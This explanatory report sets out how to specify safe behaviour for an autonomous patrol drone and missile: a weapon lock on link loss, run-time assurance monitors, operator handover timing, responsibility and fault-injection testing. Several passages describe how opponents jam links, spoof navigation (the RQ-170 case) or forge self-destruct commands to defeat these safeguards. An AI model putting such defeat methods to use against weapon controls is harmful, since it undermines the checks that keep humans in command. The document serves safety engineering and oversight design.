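The chair's explanation of that description also matters for drones that continue when jammed. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the people carrying out the attack from a class of objects from which the system itself chooses. A weapon clearly fits the description only in the second case. A drone that follows the one vehicle its operator marked may therefore not fit, while a drone that looks for any armored vehicle after losing its link would.

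States are not close to adopting a binding rule. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed in November 2026 to hold more talks, without a firm commitment to limit these weapons. It attributed the weak outcome to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

### Opponents who exploit a safe state

When the aircraft loses its link, it locks its weapon, circles for 10 minutes and leaves. An opponent who knows this can cut the link to drive it away. Suppose the recovery point is 30 minutes away and the link returns only there. If the opponent jams the link each time the aircraft reaches its patrol area, the aircraft spends 10 of every 70 minutes there, or 14 percent of its time, and an armored column can wait for it to leave before moving.

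An enemy can also target an aircraft's route home. In December 2011, Iran displayed a US RQ-170 surveillance drone it had captured. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then used false satellite navigation signals to make it land in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012, researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to bring down a small drone helicopter, which showed that at least part of the method is possible.

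This is a serious objection to a fixed timetable and route, but a weak one to locking the weapon. If the aircraft attacked whenever it lost its link, an opponent could help cause a strike by jamming it while a decoy stood next to a clinic. If the weapon locks instead, jamming can prevent a strike, but that is mainly a loss for the mission, which commanders can reduce with more aircraft or a link that is harder to jam.

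The buyer can make the rest of the safe state less predictable and more useful. Before each flight, the crew could set the waiting time, with 10 minutes as the default, and choose among several routes home. The aircraft can keep recording vehicles while it waits and send the results when the link returns. It should compare satellite navigation with its own motion sensors, and stop using the satellite signal if the two disagree. Air traffic controllers and friendly air defenses still have to know the possible routes, so the routes can't be kept fully secret.

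Self-destruction creates a different vulnerability if a radio command can trigger it in flight, because an opponent who forges the command can stop every attack. The missile should accept only commands with a valid cryptographic code, and its automatic self-destruct triggers should not depend on the radio.

The independent team that looks for the classifier's confident errors should also get the phase table and choose when to jam, what false signals to send and where to place decoys. The aircraft should fail the test if the team can make it release a weapon without a valid approval. If the team can keep the aircraft away from its patrol area, the buyer can weigh the harm to the mission against the cost of a fix.

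## Detecting degradation and switching to the safe state

The phase table lists the aircraft's default action for each phase, but some component has to detect a problem and start that action. The classifier and the autopilot are poor choices because either may be the cause. Run-time assurance uses a separate monitor that is simple enough to test thoroughly.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

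A system with run-time assurance has a primary controller and a backup controller. The primary controller, such as a neural network, does the normal job and may be too complex to verify. The backup does something much simpler, such as flying in a circle. A monitor compares the system's state with a safety boundary, and a switch selects which controller's commands take effect.

Testing the monitor separately from the autopilot can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the autopilot would leave its assigned area once every 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent this 1 time in 1,000. The aircraft then leaves its area once every 100,000 hours. Proving that rate in flight would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Testers can instead feed the monitor 2,995 dangerous commands on a test bench and measure the autopilot's own error rate in a few hundred hours of flight.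 This works only if the test commands resemble the autopilot's real mistakes.

### Inside the limits but not safe

A monitor that waits until the system crosses a limit is too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A car at speed *v* that can brake at *a* needs a distance of at least

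*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 8 meters per second squared, this car needs about 125 meters.

The same reasoning applies to the edge of the patrol aircraft's assigned area. Suppose the aircraft flies at 50 meters a second, its tightest turn has a radius of 250 meters, and the switch takes half a second. If it heads straight for the edge, it must start the switch at least 275 meters away. A wind of 15 meters a second toward the edge would carry it about 120 meters further during the turn, so the margin has to allow for wind.

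The monitor can check this in flight, many times a minute:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the aircraft by the next check.
3. From that point, it simulates the backup maneuver. The aircraft must stay inside its limits throughout and end in a condition it can hold, such as a circle.
4. If the simulated maneuver succeeds, the switch passes on the proposed command. If not, it passes on the backup's command.

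The aircraft accepts a command only if the backup could still keep it safe afterward, so a safe option always exists if the simulation is accurate. Longer simulations are more sensitive to sensor noise and model errors. Designers can instead calculate the safe region before the flight, which reduces onboard computing but becomes impractical for complicated systems. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the monitor should also check that the aircraft can still reach its recovery point.

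Some designs make the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the system safe, such as tightening a turn slightly, rather than switching abruptly to a safe state. This suits steering but not weapon release, which is either locked or unlocked.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The design with a switch is called the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper on control systems. They trace its use in aerospace to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. The standards organization ASTM turned the design into a standard for drones in 2017. According to NASA, the standard grew out of the agency's work on an aircraft with several monitors. That work included rules on when protecting human life should take priority over protecting the vehicle.

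The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds a component that checks data before the monitor uses it. The data may be impossible, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, or plausible but in conflict with other sensors. The standard also distinguishes two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means run-time assurance has failed. Once the backup is triggered, the aircraft may return to normal operation, remain under the backup's control between the two boundaries, or cross the outer boundary.

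Designers must also work out where the protection applies, which is only where the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can deal with it. If the monitor works at every height but the backup turn needs 300 meters, the aircraft has no protection below 300 meters. The standard then requires designers to keep the system out of that region.

The monitor, switch and backup also need the level of assurance that the complex controller's function requires. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a function that needs the highest design assurance level, so the components that limit the controller need that level too. A supplier can therefore use an unverified autopilot but must still verify the monitor.

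Several monitors can call for different actions at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent threat first may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted area. The patrol aircraft's contract should rank such actions in advance, although locking the weapon rarely conflicts with any of them.

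### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented military example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The primary controller is usually a human pilot, who may faint in a tight turn or lose track of the ground. The system uses satellite navigation and a terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover. When that path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

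*Point of Recovery* (Shapiro) lists the requirements for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pulls up at the wrong moment can cause a crash, and pilots will switch off one that keeps interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

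To limit nuisance activations, researchers first had to define them. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground. Based on the results, they classed an activation as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft descending at 200 meters a second loses 300 meters of height in that time.

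Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Even so, one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false activation.

Before the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below 1 in 500 with 95 percent confidence. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

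Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, perhaps because it was last updated earlier. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

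This record strongly supports automatic intervention when the boundary is physical. But the order of priorities does not transfer directly to a weapon, because pulling up needlessly can endanger a pilot, while locking a weapon needlessly usually delays its use by a few seconds. For the patrol aircraft's weapon lock, preventing an unapproved release should come before avoiding interference.

### AI flights on the X-62A

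Run-time assurance also lets engineers test software they could not otherwise trust in flight. In April 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range practice fights against a crewed F-16. If the X-62A exceeds preset limits, it can disconnect experimental software and return control to a pilot. Safety pilots on board could also switch off the AI, but DARPA said they did not need to during the fights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

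The flights are good evidence that the arrangement allows rapid development, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because nobody needed the backup during the fights and so they did not really test it. The X-62A also had people on board to take over. ASTM allows a human to serve as the backup, but the patrol aircraft cannot rely on one when its link is down.

### Why a target has no measurable boundary

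Auto GCAS can measure an aircraft's height, look up the terrain and predict the aircraft's path from physics, but no sensor measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target. That can depend on whose vehicle it is, what the people inside are doing, who is nearby and how much military advantage the strike would bring. These facts can change while the image stays the same, as when soldiers in a truck decide to surrender. People can also disguise a vehicle, a problem Auto GCAS does not face with terrain.

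A monitor that detects when a target is not lawful would therefore have to interpret the scene at least as well as the classifier and the operator together. That would make it too complex to verify, which is the problem run-time assurance is supposed to avoid.

A simple monitor can check for conditions that make the classifier's answer unreliable, such as a frozen image, an overheated sensor, low contrast, or a range or viewing angle outside the specified operating conditions. It can check whether a vehicle's apparent size fits its distance. It can also block a strike outside the approved area or after an approval has expired. Detectors of unknown objects can add a warning, but their error rates are too high for them to be the only safeguard.

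Tracking is easier to monitor than identity. A vehicle at 60 kilometers an hour moves about half a meter in the 33 milliseconds between frames, so if the tracked position jumps 8 meters to a bus, the monitor can cancel the approval. But if the bus passes close beside the vehicle, the jump may be too small to detect.

None of these checks catches the error when the classifier labels a civilian truck in a clear image as armored with high confidence. If the classifier gives 18 wrong labels an hour and 3 come from image faults, even a perfect monitor for image faults misses the other 15. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, says that assurance also requires showing that a system will not behave unexpectedly, and these monitors cannot show that for perception.

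### How often a monitor switches needlessly

A monitor that checks for degradation once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm and every alarm triggers a switch to the safe state, the monitor causes 0.36 needless switches an hour, or one every 2.8 hours. An eight-hour patrol has a 94 percent chance of at least one needless switch. If real faults occur once in 1,000 hours, the monitor gives 360 false alarms for every real fault. Five such monitors on one aircraft would cause 1.8 needless switches an hour.

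The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the hourly rate of needless switches is about

3,600 × (1/10,000)ᵏ

where *k* is the number of alarms required. Waiting also delays the response to a real fault. The next table assumes that each check has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real fault, which can begin at any moment between checks.

| Alarms in a row | One needless switch every | Average delay | Distance flown by the aircraft |
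|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 0.6 s | 30 m |
| 2 | 3 years | 1.8 s | 90 m |
| 3 | 32,000 years | 3.2 s | 160 m |

The 32,000-year figure is not credible because false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as sun glare on the lens. If one in ten of the original needless switches comes from glare that lasts five seconds, requiring three alarms still leaves one needless switch every 28 hours. To reduce these remaining switches, the supplier has to use a second kind of sensor or fix the monitor.

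A faster system has to check more often. The contract gives the missile 0.2 seconds to begin its default action, so a monitor that checks once a second is too slow. At 20 checks a second, the missile can wait for three alarms in 0.15 seconds before switching. If it switched at the first alarm, false alarms at the same rate per check would needlessly end about 4 percent of its 20-second flights.

As with a lost link, the aircraft should lock its weapon at the first alarm but fly home only if the alarm persists. If the operator needs 20 seconds to approve again, the aircraft loses about 7 seconds per hour to needless locks at a rate of 0.36 an hour. If the recovery point is 30 minutes away, each needless round trip takes an hour, and one trip after every 2.8 hours of patrol would waste about a quarter of the aircraft's time.

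### What the monitor costs

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy under test. The wrapper allows bolder tests because it can recover the vehicle if the software misbehaves. The guidebook also lists drawbacks. Monitors add complexity and use computing capacity, which can slow the system down. The safety boundary may depend on many variables and be hard to define and check in real time. The program also has to verify the monitor itself.

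Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller would be enough or if engineers can fully verify the main controller. They warn that it adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more ways in. The guidebook lists protection against corrupted code and false commands as a benefit. Run-time assurance can improve or weaken security, depending on its design. A monitor on its own computer can stop bad commands from a compromised autopilot, but one that accepts unprotected radio updates gives an attacker another target.

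A monitor can also fail silently, so it should send a regular signal to the weapon lock, which engages if the signal stops. If the monitor and the autopilot rely on the same faulty altimeter, both will use the wrong height. The monitor therefore needs at least one independent data source for checking the limits that are most dangerous to violate.

### Override, resumption and records

The contract has to state who may overrule the monitor. F-16 pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, which helped them trust it. The patrol aircraft's operator should be able to trigger the safe state at any time and cancel an unnecessary return home, but should not be able to unlock the weapon while an alarm continues. A ship's commander may need a broader override, because the crew could die if a false alarm disables the ship's gun during a missile attack.

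The requirement also has to state when normal operation may resume. If labeling stops when image contrast falls below 30 percent and restarts as soon as it rises above 30 percent, patchy haze could switch labeling on and off every few seconds. Restarting only after contrast has stayed above 40 percent for 30 seconds prevents this. Flight and labeling can resume automatically, but the weapon should stay locked until the operator approves again, because an approval given before the alarm may no longer fit the scene.

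Records are necessary to tell a good intervention from a needless one. After the 2016 recovery, the student's instructor did not know whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording. The following requirement uses placeholder numbers and leaves lost links to their own clause:

> The system shall lock the weapon within half a second of the first alarm from any monitor. It shall return from the patrol area only if an alarm persists for 10 seconds. Together, the monitors shall cause no more than one needless lock per 10 flight hours and one needless return per 500. The operator may cancel a return but shall not be able to unlock the weapon during an alarm. After the alarm ends, the weapon shall stay locked until the operator gives a new approval. For every alarm, the system shall record the time, the sensor readings, the limit, the software version,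 the action taken and any override. Testers shall inject 473 faults, of which the monitors shall miss no more than one. They shall also replay 1,500 hours of fault-free recordings, during which no needless return shall occur.

The fault test shows with 95 percent confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of faults like those injected, and the replay shows with the same confidence that needless returns stay within their limit. A monitor with the error rate in the example would fail the limit on locks. To meet it, a monitor that checks once a second could give no more than one false alarm in 36,000 checks, and several monitors together could give no more than one in the same period.

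## Handing control back to an operator in time

The default action a monitor triggers is safe but often wasteful. For example, the aircraft may lose sight of a vehicle it was following because it avoided a hazard that was not there. An operator might make a better choice, but must first notice the handover request, work out what is happening and decide what to do. A referred image can wait in a queue, but the operator has to respond to a handover request before the aircraft reaches the hazard.

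### Losing track while the machine works

An operator who has only been watching is at a disadvantage when taking back control. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure, and how well they understood it depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out for themselves and were passively taking in information.

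Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Letting the computer carry out the actions helped performance most while the computer worked, but people recovered less well when it failed. The division of work that gives the best results in normal operation can therefore be a poor choice when an operator may have to take over.

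Operators also have to know what the automation is doing. An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, according to slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company.

On the patrol aircraft, the operator could plan each closer pass instead of watching the software do it. When a request came, the operator would already know where the aircraft was going and why. But planning takes time away from judging images, so the buyer has to decide which matters more.

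### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, measured from the request or the hazard's appearance to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

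Much of this range reflects how much time drivers had. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had a reason to hurry. Other differences appeared when researchers changed one condition within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
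|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning rest on five or fewer studies each.

A time budget based on the average takeover time would be too short for many people. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and points out that takeover times are skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the average. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed response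 times, one such driver in 100 would need more than 10 seconds.

The true figures may be worse, because the reported averages leave out some drivers in these experiments who never responded. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the 2019 analysis, note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from the extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish what time budget is safe.

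### Quick takeovers and good ones

Takeover time ends at the driver's first response, whether or not it is the right one. Researchers commonly count turning the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10 percent of the way as a response. A startled driver who jerks the wheel toward another car can therefore record a short takeover time.

Several experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering harshly. Liang and colleagues similarly conclude that drivers with very little time respond quickly but badly, and that results improve once the time allowed exceeds the time they need. However, drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the time allowed to the driver and the situation by adding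 a buffer to the predicted takeover time, though they say the idea needs more research.

Operators can still steer poorly after they first move the controls. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers' steering was unsteady for up to about 40 seconds after they took over. An operator who takes over steering the aircraft could have the same trouble, so a handover is safer if the operator only chooses among maneuvers and the autopilot flies them.

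### One operator and several vehicles

Military operators may have to divide their attention among several vehicles. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles to new targets in mid-flight. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

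The patrol aircraft's operator is already close to that level, because reviewing 120 referred images an hour takes two thirds of the operator's time. An operator who also has to answer handover requests needs fewer images or someone else to review them.

The experiment used highly autonomous missiles that needed only occasional new instructions, so its results do not show that one person can supervise 12 patrol aircraft. An operator can supervise fewer aircraft if they need help more often or for longer each time.

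### What carries over from cars

Driving experiments show what makes a handover faster more reliably than they show how many seconds it takes. Nearly all of them used simulators. Soares, Lobo and colleagues explain in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021) that simulators can reproduce situations too risky to test on a real road. But drivers may feel less pressure to react when they cannot be hurt. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably show the direction of an effect correctly even if the times are wrong.

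Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which took about 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were testing the cars and expected to take over, which probably made them faster. Military operators could have the same advantage, because they can train for handovers and their commanders can forbid them to hold a phone.

Other differences make the military task harder. A driver sits in the vehicle, sees the whole road and has braked thousands of times. A drone operator sees part of the scene through a camera, with a delay, and may first have to work out which aircraft needs help. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance* finds that drivers take longer after activities that occupy their hands or block their view of the road. An operator typing a report or studying another aircraft's video is similarly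 occupied.

A military operator's decision may also be harder than a driver's. Braking for an obstacle is usually sensible even if the driver has not identified it, but a decision that involves a weapon may depend on who is in a vehicle. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that human-factors solutions for military autonomy are immature and difficult to borrow from commercial fields. It adds that reaction time and accuracy may not be enough to measure how well people and autonomous systems work together. A buyer can reasonably adopt audible warnings and regular practice from the driving research, but has to measure how long its own operators take to regain control.

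### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how to write a handover rule that still works if nobody answers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometers an hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between directions. A handover works as follows:

1. The system detects a situation it cannot handle and sends the driver a "transition demand". This is a visual signal plus a sound or vibration.
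2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not normally stop the car.
3. After at most 4 seconds, the warning becomes stronger and must include a vibration or other physical signal if the car is moving.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimum risk maneuver, which brings the car to a stop. It may not start this earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

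The 10 seconds are a minimum wait before the fallback, and the regulation allows for drivers who cannot take over in that time. At 130 kilometers an hour, the car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 meters per second squared, the normal limit for the maneuver, takes another 9 seconds and 163 meters. For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the system has to demand a takeover early enough for the car to stop before it. At 130 kilometers an hour, that means at least 524 meters before the motorway ends.

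The regulation also requires the system to check throughout the trip that the driver can respond. The system must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. During a demand, a driver who is holding the wheel takes over only by overriding the system through steering, braking or accelerating, or once the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from gaze direction.

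Newer rules still require a fallback. China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a minimum risk maneuver if the user fails to take over, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, draft Regulation 185, is still in a six-month objection period that began on July 30, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

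The rule's structure can be applied to the patrol aircraft, but its figure of 10 seconds cannot, because the aircraft is unable to stop and must keep enough room for a safe maneuver.

### Thirty seconds and five seconds

Suppose the aircraft has slowed to 40 meters a second for a closer pass over a vehicle. Its camera shows a thin vertical line ahead, which could be a radio mast or a scratch on the lens. By default, the aircraft swerves 45 meters to one side and breaks off the pass, and may lose the vehicle among the trees. If the line stays in the same place in the image as the aircraft turns slightly, an operator can tell that it is a scratch and let the pass continue.

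The swerve takes 3 seconds at 10 meters per second squared, and switching to it takes another half second. Suppose also that the monitor needs 1 second to detect the problem, the link adds 1 second in each direction, and the operator needs 12 seconds to understand the situation. The time left depends on how far away the line is when it first becomes visible:

| | 1,200 meters away | 200 meters away |
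|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft reaches the line | 30 s | 5 s |
| Switch and swerve | −3.5 s | −3.5 s |
| Detection | −1 s | −1 s |
| **Time budget** | **25.5 s** | **0.5 s** |
| Link delay, both directions | −2 s | −2 s |
| Understanding the situation | −12 s | −12 s |
| **Left to decide and act** | **11.5 s** | **None** |

If deciding and acting take 6 seconds, a handover at 1,200 meters leaves 5.5 seconds to spare. The shortest workable distance is 980 meters, which allows exactly the 24.5 seconds that all the steps take.

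At 200 meters, the request and the answer could not cross the link in time even if the operator responded instantly. If the operator took 2.25 seconds, the average for drivers in urgent situations, then detection, link delay and response would total 5.25 seconds, by which time the aircraft would have reached the mast. The monitor therefore has to start the swerve without waiting for the operator's answer.

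Warning operators earlier gains more time than getting them to react faster. A camera that can detect the line from 200 meters farther away adds 5 seconds, while drivers who had taken over once before were only about 1 second faster. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend sensors with a longer range. But a line is fainter at 1,400 meters, so the software will mistake more scratches for masts and send more needless takeover requests.

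The same calculation rules out a handover after the missile's release. The missile flies for 20 seconds and can divert until 5 seconds before impact, so the handover would have to finish within 15 seconds. It would take 20, with 2 for link delay and 18 for the operator. An operator who is already watching the missile can still call off the strike, because they do not have to work out the situation from scratch. The contract should require an abort button for the operator but should not make the missile's safety depend on anyone pressing it.

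### Clauses for a handover requirement

The times in this requirement come from the example, and the other numbers are placeholders:

The system shall request a handover only if the operator will have at least 18 seconds to answer after link delay. If less time remains, it shall take the default action at once and inform the operator. Each request shall use a sound reserved for handovers and pause the queue of referred images. It shall show the live image, the aircraft involved, the problem, the operator's choices, the seconds remaining and what the aircraft will do if nobody answers. The aircraft shall remain under its own control, with its weapon locked, until it receives one of the listed choices and confirms it to the operator. The warning shall become louder after 4 seconds without an answer. If no answer arrives in time, the aircraft shall begin the default action while there is still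 time to complete it safely, and shall ignore any later answer until that action is complete. An operator shall have no more than one open request, and any other aircraft that needs a decision during that time shall take its default action. The system shall make no more than one unnecessary request per 10 flight hours. In simulator trials with unannounced requests, testers shall show with 95 percent confidence that operators choose an acceptable option in time in at least 95 percent of cases.

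The minimum warning time should come from those trials, because the 18 seconds are an assumption. If one operator in 20 needs 25 seconds, the buyer can raise the minimum to 25, which increases the shortest workable distance from 980 meters to 1,260. The line at 1,200 meters would then be too close for a handover.

Asking the operator to choose an option is better confirmation than an "OK" button, which the operator can press out of habit. It is still a weaker check than the one for drivers, because an operator can also pick an option without looking. The trials should include cases in which the most common choice is wrong.

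The aircraft ignores late answers because the operator's picture is out of date. With a delay of 1 second in each direction, the aircraft flies at least 80 meters between sending an image and receiving the operator's answer. An instruction to continue straight ahead could arrive halfway through the swerve and turn the aircraft back toward the mast.

The limit on simultaneous requests matters once an operator supervises several aircraft. Suppose one person supervises four aircraft, someone else reviews the images, and each aircraft requests a handover twice an hour. If the requests are independent and each takes 18 seconds to answer, there is about a 3 percent chance that another aircraft sends a request while the operator is answering the first. But haze can reach all four aircraft at once and trigger simultaneous requests. The second aircraft would then get its answer after 36 seconds, so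 it would have to detect the problem at least 1,700 meters away. With the limit, the operator helps one aircraft and the other three take their default actions.

Default actions can also conflict. Two aircraft flying close together might both swerve into the same space, so the supplier has to make sure in advance that their escape paths stay apart.

### Who answers for a late handover

Suppose the designers ignored the calculation and programmed the aircraft to request a handover at 200 meters. After a crash, the log would show that the software had given control to the operator, who had not responded. An investigator could easily blame the operator, although nobody could have responded in time.

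*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) named the problem of a person taking the blame for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A fatal crash in 2018 supports the criticism, but only in part. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it, too late for anyone to use. But the operator's job was to watch the road throughout the trip, and investigators concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to react. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was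 responsible for failing to watch the road, and Uber was responsible for the late alert and for a design that relied so heavily on one person's attention.

One reply to the criticism is that rules can assign responsibility according to who has control. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. Similarly, under UN Regulation 157 the system performs the driving task, while a separate UN regulation on driver assistance leaves responsibility with the driver because the system does not completely take over. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, removing continuous human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

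This reply is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't specify when control passes to the operator. If control passes as soon as the request appears, a designer can shift responsibility to the operator by having the system sound an alarm just before a crash. Under the patrol aircraft's requirement, control passes only when the system confirms the operator's choice, so a late alarm notifies the operator but does not transfer control.

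People should be held responsible for the choices they really had, because somebody has to answer for what a weapon does, and blaming only the machine could leave nobody responsible. An operator who approves a strike on a vehicle that is clearly a bus should answer for it, and so should one who ignores a clear request with 20 seconds left because of a phone call. This reasoning doesn't justify blaming an operator for the last half second before a crash.

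An operator with four aircraft and a full queue of images may miss even a timely request to take control, through no fault of their own. The responsibility may then lie with the commander who assigned the work. The guidebook lists "misaligned responsibility, authority, and accountability" among the risks of getting the balance of human involvement wrong.

The contract can require a log that preserves the evidence, though it cannot settle who is legally at fault. For every handover request, the log should record when the problem became detectable, when the operator's screen showed it, how many seconds remained and what else the operator was doing. It should also keep the video as the operator saw it, including the delay, because the aircraft's own recording may be sharper and show the mast a second earlier.

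## Testing the complete behavior and accepting the system

Each of the aircraft's requirements has its own test, but in flight the requirements depend on each other. For example, a late alarm leaves the operator less time, and a handover request pauses the queue of referred images. Acceptance tests must therefore also cover the whole sequence, from the first sign of a problem to the aircraft's final action.

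### Why parts that pass can fail together

Suppose a contract requires the monitors to detect 95 percent of problems, the switch to the safe state to work 99 percent of the time and operators to answer 90 percent of requests in time. If a system just meets all three and the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

Each part has passed its own test, yet 15 problems in 100 end badly. In about 9 of those, the operator does not respond but the aircraft is already in its safe state, so the main harm is to the mission. In the other 6, the monitor misses the problem or the switch fails, and the aircraft continues as before. A contract should set a separate limit for each of these two outcomes.

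The patrol aircraft's own clauses are stricter. Its monitors may miss 1 percent of faults, its weapon lock may fail once in 1,000 cases, and its operators must choose well in 95 percent of cases. Together, these limits allow a success rate as low as 94 percent, and about 1 problem in 90 may never reach the safe state.

Whether the failures are independent makes only a modest difference here. With rates of 95, 99 and 90 percent, the sequence succeeds between 84 and 90 percent of the time, however the failures overlap. The greater danger is that testers measured each rate in easy conditions. If haze lowers detection to 80 percent and timely answers to 70 percent, the success rate drops to 55 percent.

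Delays add up too. The handover at 1,200 meters had 5.5 seconds to spare. If detection, the link and the operator's display each take 2 seconds longer than planned, the operator runs out of time, even if each delay is within its own limit.

### Injecting faults and following their effects

Testers deliberately cause faults, a practice called fault injection, because a failure such as a camera losing its cooling may not happen during a test flight. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends an interface that lets testers change sensor readings, insert software faults and override control software. It warns that injected faults may not be fully realistic. To simulate the cooling failure, testers should raise the temperature reading and also feed in washed-out images, because with sharp images they would test only the system's response to the temperature reading.

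Failure path testing follows a sequence of events that could end in an unwanted outcome. Testers check that the aircraft takes the right default action, reports the fault to the operator, records it and recovers if it can. The guidebook's test conditions include crashes, slow networks, full memory and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events comes first.

Suppose an operator's approval reaches the aircraft just after a monitor has locked the weapon. The approval may undo the lock if the software has not finished processing it. If this can happen only in the first 10 milliseconds after the lock, testers who send approvals at random moments over 20 seconds will trigger the error about once in 2,000 attempts. If they instead send the approval at the moment of the lock and delay it by another 5 milliseconds on each new attempt, they will trigger the error within the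 first few attempts.

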